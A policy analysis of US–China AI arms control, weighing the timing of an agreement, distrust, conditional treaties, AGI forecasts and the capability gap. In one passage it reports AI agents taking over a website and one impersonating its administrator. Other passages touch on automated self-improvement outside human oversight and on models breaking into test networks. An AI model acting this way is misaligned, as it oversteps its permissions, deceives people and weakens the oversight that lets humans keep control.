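Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose a deal later as well as now. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They think China favors limits on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies obey while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies do not. They also think China favors limits because it is behind, and anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

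McGuire also expects a country that is behind to want limits on the leader. He hopes to get China to restrain itself in exchange for those limits, whereas Dodge and Hochberg think it would only pretend to do so. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Their evidence about China comes mainly from its conduct under trade agreements, where the stakes and the means of checking compliance are different.

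Like Kissinger and Allison, they think inspectors can't count AI systems like warheads. A single model can switch between legal work, phishing emails and protein design within a day, "with no inspectable change in inventory." Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent. Yet they show that the existing controls leak badly. Singapore has charged three men with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted chips were going, and at least 11 Chinese organizations sought access to such chips through cloud services. This also counts against their own policy, because Washington would have to trace the chips without China agreeing to inspections.

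Dodge and Hochberg write that the American and allied hold on key technologies has an estimated "half-life" of five to ten years, and that strict controls could achieve the longer figure. The Kissinger interview gives the same range, but here it describes how long American leverage will last. Counted from 2026, that means 2031 to 2036. The estimate is best read as a rough guess. The works they cite for it date from 2022 to 2024, so some of that time may already have passed, and according to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article where the figure appears, with the two of them editing.

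### What would end the chance

On this view, the chance for a good agreement ends if China catches up, because Beijing would then have no reason to accept terms that favor the United States. McGuire goes further and thinks an effective agreement is impossible while China merely believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking the terms. By that standard, verified limits are not yet achievable.

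An early concession could also end the chance to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment uses "chips for safety" to describe deals in which the United States would ease its export controls. If China later broke its side of such a deal, Washington could stop further chip sales but couldn't recover the chips already sold, or the models Chinese companies had trained on them. The United States would be unable to enforce the agreement and would have less to offer or threaten in the next negotiation.

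If American control over chips and chipmaking tools weakens within five to ten years, people who want to wait need the United States to widen its lead and use it to get an agreement before that happens.

### The reply from Brookings

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander answered McGuire in a July 2026 commentary for the Brookings Institution, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Schonander is a former American diplomat. They object to treating the dialogue as a negotiation in which each side gives something up. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet often and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and keep those models under control. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, for its own reasons. Red lines might come later, once the talks had restored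 some trust.

Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that neither country's decision to keep humans in charge depended on the other's promise, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Like McGuire, they want export controls kept out of the talks, but they also say the talks should not be used to limit Chinese capabilities, which is the purpose of export controls. If the Americans pressed China to restrict its open-weight models, for example, Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

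The two plans are closer in the short term than this suggests, because McGuire would also confine the current talks to safety and leave limits until later. They differ mainly on whether Washington should work toward those limits by trying to widen the gap.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, give a good reason not to wait for a larger American lead before making a deal. They cite an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Better testing might make the next such model safer, whereas a wider American lead would at most delay it. But they underestimated diplomacy in July, when they thought that a crisis-management mechanism with red lines, suggested by the industry analyst Paul Triolo, was too much to hope for in the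 next phase. By September the two presidents had agreed on an incident channel, although they had set no red lines.

Another objection, which MacCarthy and Schonander do not raise, is that export controls push China to make its own chips, which gradually weakens the pressure. Bessent's remarks in November give this some support. He said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license but had ordered few while it tried to build its own chip industry. But he also thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind," in which case the controls could keep hurting China for a long time. Even if Washington relaxed the rules, China might still want its own chips in case a later president tightened them again.

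Defenders of pressure can answer that sharing methods works only where a country loses little by restraining itself. Werbach, who favors cooperation on the safety of frontier models, concedes that many of their dangerous uses have military or intelligence value. For instance, neither country is likely to give up its ability to find unknown flaws in an enemy's software, and comparing tests would not change that.

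They can also point to November 2026 as evidence that pressure and talks are compatible. Washington announced tighter chip restrictions on November 16, and three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called relations stable and improving. However, the summit produced no defined limits on AI development. Under McGuire's theory, Beijing would offer such limits only after the gap grew much wider, so a summit three days after the announcement could not test it.

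## The case that there is no fixed deadline

Some writers doubt that the chance for a good agreement will end on a single date, although the cases for haste and for waiting both assume that it will run out. Some of these writers think AI will change the world slowly enough for governments to adjust. Others expect chances to come and go with crises, and others want a treaty that takes effect only when danger signs appear. The most pessimistic think distrust has prevented any chance from arising. These views call for different policies, and accepting one is no reason to accept the others.

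### AI may spread slowly

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people adopt the products, and organizations, laws and habits then change to make good use of them. Each step can go only so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

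If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no single model release will make it too late for an agreement to help. If the two governments learned in 2030 that AI was causing accidents in hospitals, they could still write rules for it, because most hospitals would not have finished reorganizing around it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

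The rapid progress of 2026 has not changed Narayanan's mind. In a July keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity." His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its work, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan pointed out that the chart still showed none of the work at the highest level of automation. He added that people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point, he wrote, but they release software only moderately faster. He predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most office jobs would cause no sudden jump,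 because people would still do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

AI use can spread quickly without changing how organizations do their main work. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organizations have adopted AI. A hospital whose staff draft letters with a chatbot has adopted AI without changing how it treats patients. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting the technology "in the most normal way imaginable."

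Armies may adopt AI faster than other organizations because commanders can order their forces to use it. The Pentagon's Maven system already had thousands of users in 2025. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to bring a "profound reordering" of what determines military power.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for attackers, who can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational change. Their view of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They think restrictions on access can provide a delay of a few months at most, because rivals soon match the leading models and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find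 their own software flaws, and improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. They don't expect this to go smoothly, and recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defenses improved.

On this argument, there is no deadline for managing AI's economic effects, but defenses against misuse are still urgent. Each country can build most of those defenses without the other's consent. An incident channel would fit this policy well, unlike Niall Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of models like Mythos.

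A good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view has to examine what happens inside the laboratories. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on feedback from real use. They would be wrong if AI systems improved very rapidly with little outside use or human direction and then transformed economies or armies within a year or two. One impressive model would not refute them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who were won over by GPT-5's disappointing performance might have misunderstood the thesis, and the same reasoning applies to models that exceed expectations.

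Some evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as in two earlier years. METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI's help in writing code. A doubling at one company is hardly the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind, but a few more doublings in quick succession would be hard to call normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a critic's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

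A median forecast also leaves room for much faster outcomes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts that chance above 50%. A government that shared Erdil's view could plan for decades of adjustment and still want some protection in place before 2029.

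### Chances may come and go

Governments often make more than one agreement on the same weapon. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, pairs military technologies with the agreements that followed them. For chemical weapons, it lists both the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol, signed in 1925 after the gas attacks of the First World War, banned their use in war. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also banned their possession and set up an inspectorate, so states that failed to ban possession in the 1920s were still able to do so 68 years later.

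States can limit a weapon at many stages, from research and production to deployment and use, so negotiators who are too late for one stage can turn to another (CNAS, 2022). Even if the United States and China can no longer stop each other from building AI for cyberattacks, for example, they could still agree not to use it against hospitals.

Crises often create openings for cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins whose victims included another AI company, Hugging Face. Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. In September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to regular talks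 and an incident channel. But officials from the two countries had already discussed guardrails in May, so the break-ins may only have sped up a process already under way. The break-ins also led to no limits on AI development.

The two chemical weapons agreements were 68 years apart, and in between states built up large stockpiles and sometimes used them. A new crisis can make an agreement politically possible again, but it won't remove open-weight models from the computers of people who have downloaded them or make an army less dependent on AI. Recurring chances are therefore a good reason to doubt that agreement will become impossible, but it could still come too late or be unenforceable.

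Anyone who expects such openings has reason to prepare for them. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a strategy for doing so from the research organization RAND. RAND thinks the path to superintelligence is too uncertain for the United States to commit to one plan, so the country should invest now in keeping its options open. It would develop ways to see what AI others are building, technology to verify possible agreements, and "break-glass plans" for crises. RAND's aims include securing American advantage, but the same preparations would help negotiators. If a frightening accident made both presidents willing, for six months, to accept inspections, they could use that time only if engineers had already tested the equipment.

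If both governments acknowledged a serious AI accident and then refused to talk for a long time, that would count heavily against this view. So would a chance to cooperate that came only after the technology had made every useful agreement unenforceable.

### A treaty could wait for danger signs

The four-step plan for a conditional treaty proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum would remove the need to guess the date. The article proposing it first appeared in the South China Morning Post after the 2025 tariff talks.

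1. Trump and Xi sign a treaty against developing unsafe AI, and other countries follow. It leaves developers alone for the time being.
2. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, with China as a member, judges whether models are safe.
3. Governments use their control over compute to make developers cooperate with the institutes. Both countries accept the same controls, which replace the ones the United States now imposes on China alone.
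4. When a model comes too close to posing a global threat, the restrictions take effect.

The reasoning is that neither government will restrain its own companies while it fears giving the other an advantage, whereas a treaty would bind both. The plan borrows from the "if-then" policies of leading laboratories, under which a developer promises in advance to adopt safeguards if a model acquires a given dangerous ability. People who disagree about dates, such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, could both support the plan.

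The article gives no measurable trigger, though others have suggested candidates. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, AI scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines, including AI that copies itself autonomously and AI that helps develop weapons. Narayanan thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is a better target for regulation than a compute threshold, because humans could lose control at that point. He quotes OpenAI's similar view that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." Inspectors would still have to decide how much human involvement counts as control, and a company could try to evade the rule by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

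Governments probably would not accept the trigger when it came. One country's developers would reach it first, at present probably America's. If the restrictions applied only to the model that had reached the trigger, American work would stop while Chinese developers caught up. If they applied to everyone, China would be stuck in second place. Under either rule, one government would have a strong reason to dispute the finding that the trigger had been reached. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger.

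The AI safety institutes proposed as judges have also lost political support. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name that December. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, which comes close to describing a network able to halt an American training run.

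The signs might also come too late or stay hidden. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old website and one of them posed as its administrator. The company seems to have known about it for many months before the public did. A treaty could require prompt reports, but officials would still need time to act on them. Suppose the institutes took three months to confirm a danger sign and the governments took another three to stop the work. A sign that appeared eight months before the danger would be early enough. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same sign would give only four months' warning, and the restrictions would arrive too late even though nobody had broken the treaty.

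AI developers' own if-then policies offer an easy way to test whether a conditional treaty would work. If developers weaken their thresholds as their models approach them, or if testers find dangerous abilities only after release, governments should not rely on such a treaty. If developers stop at their own thresholds while competitors keep going, that would be good evidence for the treaty.

### Distrust may have prevented any opening

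Even a well-designed treaty needs two governments willing to sign it, and Xiao Qian explains why the United States and China might not be. American officials, she writes, first saw AI as a general-purpose technology, then as the core of national competition, and finally as a national security priority, a shift scholars call securitization. Each government now judges a proposal first by whether it helps the other side, even when both understand the danger. AI deepens the suspicion because outsiders cannot easily tell what a system can do or what its owner intends. On this view, the two governments will not reach an agreement, however quickly or slowly they move, unless their relationship changes.

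American sources describe much the same distrust from the other side. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) found the proposal's substance familiar and thought that "the institutional architecture is the point." Trump said in his September 2026 speech to the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). RAND instead describes the competition as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale AI risk. A country could compete hard in the other four and still gain by cooperating in that one.

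Xiao's account doesn't support the claim that there was never a window. She recalls that for much of the past decade researchers from both countries met at the same conferences and companies both competed and collaborated, so there was once some openness to lose. She also thinks limited cooperation can work without much trust. It could begin with a crisis hotline and shared information about AI failures, to prevent miscalculation. The two governments made roughly this kind of agreement in September 2026, while still deeply suspicious of each other. Those agreements refute the broad claim that distrust rules out all cooperation, but not the narrower claim that no opening for verified limits has yet appeared. The narrower claim would also be refuted if both governments accepted a limit that required significant sacrifices while relations were bad.

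Researchers kept working together while official cooperation shrank. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, collected the evidence in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), written before the September talks. Li judged that the two governments were further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade, but that cooperation in research had "intensified."

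| Joint effort | Began | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | October 2019 | 12 rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts | A glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, last updated in January 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Five sessions | The five red lines of March 2024, among other statements |
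| Singapore Consensus on research priorities | 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | A shared list of the most urgent problems in AI safety research |

These figures show that the contacts survived and that researchers created new forums after 2023, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation grew. Li gives no yearly count of jointly written papers and does not say how many of the 88 signatories were American or Chinese. If the number of joint papers fell after January 2025, that would undermine the claim that cooperation intensified.

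Li convincingly explains why the contacts lasted. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so no government could end it by withdrawing support. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on senior politicians and contracted sharply when they lost interest during Trump's first term. But the same independence from government limits what the researchers can achieve. American participants have little contact with the security think tanks that shape policy in Washington. Chinese research bodies are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes foreign colleagues less sure of their independence. Nobody has a formal way to pass the glossary's definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards. Li doubted that the two governments would set up any framework for cooperation on AI during Trump's term, but they have since agreed to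 hold the SI Dialogue, where officials could use the glossary.

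## How soon AI could make an agreement too late

People who expect AI to advance too fast for any agreement usually have one of three milestones in mind: AGI, AI that does AI research without people, or AI that gives one state a decisive military advantage. These could arrive years apart. When each arrives matters to diplomats only if an agreement would be harder to reach or less useful afterward, and the reasons for thinking so differ by milestone.

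### What each milestone would change

A government that had AGI would find it hard to give up, because it could do most office work, plan military operations and analyze intelligence. Thieves could also copy the software quickly, so a treaty against building AGI might come too late once the first version existed. But "AGI" can refer to very different systems. If an AI only matched a typical person at most mental tasks, the two countries would still have use for a channel to communicate about incidents, or a shared test of whether AI systems help people make biological weapons. Nuclear history is also evidence against treating the invention of AGI as the deadline. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, while it alone had the bomb, and the proposal failed. The superpowers reached their nuclear agreements after both had tested bombs. If AI changes economies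 as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments would also have time to write rules after AGI is built.

Automated AI research is a more convincing deadline for verified limits, because each generation of AI could build the next one sooner, until a year's progress took a few weeks. Officials who needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons could not keep a limit up to date at that pace. The country in front would also expect its lead to grow, which would make the commitment problem worse. However, AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which take time to make and install.

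The prospect of automated research may also make some people more willing to agree. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), on which AI developers could base common limits. Each company would wait at a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Both companies are American, and if only American companies observed a limit, Chinese companies would be free to overtake them.

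A decisive military advantage would do the most harm to diplomacy. A state able to disarm its rival would have little reason to bargain, and the rival would have a reason to act first, a danger Niall Ferguson describes. Such an advantage is probably also the hardest of the three to reach. To disarm a nuclear power, AI would have to help find its submarines and mobile missiles and break into its computers, all at about the same time, and the attacker would have to be nearly certain of success. Forecasting AI's abilities isn't enough to predict when that might happen, because an advantage also depends on what the other side has.

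### The forecasts

Two founders of Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, forecast in the fall of 2026 when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. On November 25, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis had narrowed his forecast for AGI to two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*. He gave the forecast in an interview in The Wall Street Journal's magazine, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the years as 2028 or 2029.

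Hassabis and Legg may disagree less than their dates suggest. Hassabis's definition requires human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Hardly any human would pass that test, so a system could meet Legg's definition well before it met Hassabis's. Hassabis also gave no probability for his range of dates.

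The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario made the most aggressive forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI in a strong sense. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

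Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

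They then projected several trends forward. One is "research taste," the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Extending its recent growth in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they are far from independent because most of them depend on what happened at one company over a few months.

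Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors wouldn't see it. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another interpretation, in which Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI did from large-scale training of models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI coders had caused the second jump, one might expect the overall frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. This interpretation would undercut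 the idea that AI is already accelerating its own development. It would weaken the case for the 2027 date less, because the research-taste projection assumes only that the recent pace continues.

The group's changing forecasts are a better reason for caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, moved his median date from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He then moved his median for a lesser milestone, AI that can replace all of a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should respond to evidence, and these dates don't all refer to the same milestone, but negotiators planning several years of talks can't rely on an estimate that moves by years within months.

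Thomas Kwa of METR used a simpler model and got a later date, forecasting that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. METR's *Notes* page lists the model under February 2026, before most of the evidence of faster progress appeared.

Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

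### How fast AI is improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes people. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, METR researcher David Rein discussed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeded on about half of the software tasks that take people that long, not that it worked for that long itself. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. For more recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

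In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The models kept improving quickly at coding, where a computer can check the answer, but did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Judging which questions are worth pursuing is a large part of research, so these failures make the earliest forecasts for an automated researcher less likely to be right.

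The time horizon also has problems as a measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, so some of the early growth required relatively little improvement in ability. But above 30 minutes, where current models are, difficulty rises more or less steadily with task length, so the finding casts little doubt on the recent trend.

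Naam (2026) makes a more serious complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared projections from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If task length in real work doubles every four months, it would reach the benchmark figure about 20 months late, moving a forecast of mid-2027 to early 2029. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

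Pretraining loss, by contrast, has recently begun to fall faster. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The lines show loss falling by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

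This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Over those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The slow period that makes the new pace look dramatic was therefore slow only for pretraining.

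The change may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then got two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small.

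Broader measures of ability show a steadier climb. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it rose from 155 to just over 162, or about 15 points a year. In a separate comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration in the one that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

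Until researchers understand the loss figures better, the index is probably the safer guide for estimating a deadline. It still implies rapid change, because at 14 points a year the best models would gain 28 points in two years, about the difference between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

### Cyber tests and Kissinger's other forecast

AI's effect on a war is hard to measure in advance, but testers can measure how well it breaks into computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had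 broken into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke into it.

The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favored the attacker because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A defense ministry would be a harder target, and its defenders could use AI too. The results are therefore far from showing that either country could disarm the other. An American advantage might also be brief. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

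Within eight months, AI models went from first getting through a weakly defended network to reliably getting through a hardened one. If negotiators had based a limit on the most dangerous hacking abilities known in April, they would have had to rewrite it before the end of the year.

These tests also help to judge a side forecast that Kissinger made in 2023. According to The Economist's article about the interview, he believed AI would become a key factor in security within five years, or by May 2028. "Key factor" is vague, but on any ordinary reading the forecast has come true about a year and a half early. The Pentagon has announced an "AI-first" force, people are using AI agents in real cyberattacks, and Trump and Xi have discussed AI at their summits. That does little to confirm the deadline, because the two governments agreed to the SI Dialogue and an incident channel after AI had become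 important to security, and partly because of that importance.

### The interests of the forecasters

Legg and Hassabis helped found a company that builds AI, and talk of imminent AGI can attract investors, customers and staff. Anthropic, whose speedup the shortest forecasts rely on, had a very large stock market listing shortly before METR's November update, Newsroom America reports. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and people inside the laboratories see models that nobody else has seen. They also have reasons to keep quiet, because warnings about dangerous AI make regulation more likely and disclosures can help competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss figures gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of where it stands.

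The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a date in 2027 makes that case more urgent. However, during 2025, when progress seemed slower, the project moved its dates later, which it would be unlikely to do if it chose dates for their effect. METR doesn't sell AI either, though it depends on companies for access and let Anthropic decide which confidential facts to remove. Skeptics who have publicly bet on slow progress also have reputations to protect.

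Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An agreement or a frightening accident could lead to such a slowdown, so the chance that the AI they describe will arrive by a given year is somewhat lower than their figures, though nobody knows by how much.

### From a forecast of AI to a closing date

To turn an AI forecast into a date for diplomacy, one has to add the time between the milestone and the end of the chance to agree. For example, Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% probability that AI will beat top experts before 2028. Suppose such AI would end the chance for verified limits five years after it arrived. The probability that it would do so before 2033 is then also 35 to 65%.

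Shorter lags also require odds for later years. For illustration, we assume that in each year from 2028 on, the AI has a 15% chance of arriving if it hasn't already.

| Time from the AI's arrival to the end of the chance | The AI must arrive before | Probability that the chance ends before 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | 71–84% |
| Two years | 2031 | 60–79% |
| Five years | 2028 | 35–65% |

The first two rows depend on the assumed 15%. Doubling it to 30% would raise the first row to 89–94% and leave the last unchanged. All three rows also depend on the assumption that such AI would end the chance to cooperate. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, every figure halves, and the last row falls to about 18–33%.

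The choice of forecaster matters at least as much as the lag. If AI research is automated in about 2032, as Kwa forecasts, the chance would end just within the ten years with no lag, and in about 2034 with a two-year lag. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would put the probability of the chance ending before 2033 below one half even with no lag. The claim that the chance will probably end within Kissinger's ten years therefore depends on either a very early date for AI or a moderately early date and a short lag.

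Some agreements, such as a rule about how companies may automate AI research, have to be in force before the development they govern. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, the two governments have about 13 months, and a rule that takes two years to negotiate would come too late. Even if the rule took effect in time, falling compute needs could make it unenforceable.

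## How the gap between American and Chinese AI affects the willingness to agree

A government's interest in a deal depends on which country it expects to have the better AI and on how soon dangerous AI arrives. McGuire wants a longer American lead before serious negotiations, while the China Books Review essay predicts no credible negotiations until China has comparable capabilities. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months, so it is hard to say which of these conditions is closer to being met.

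### Measuring the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a model's test score and find the date a rival first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3 with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears and shrinks it, so careful measurements taken a month apart can give quite different gaps.

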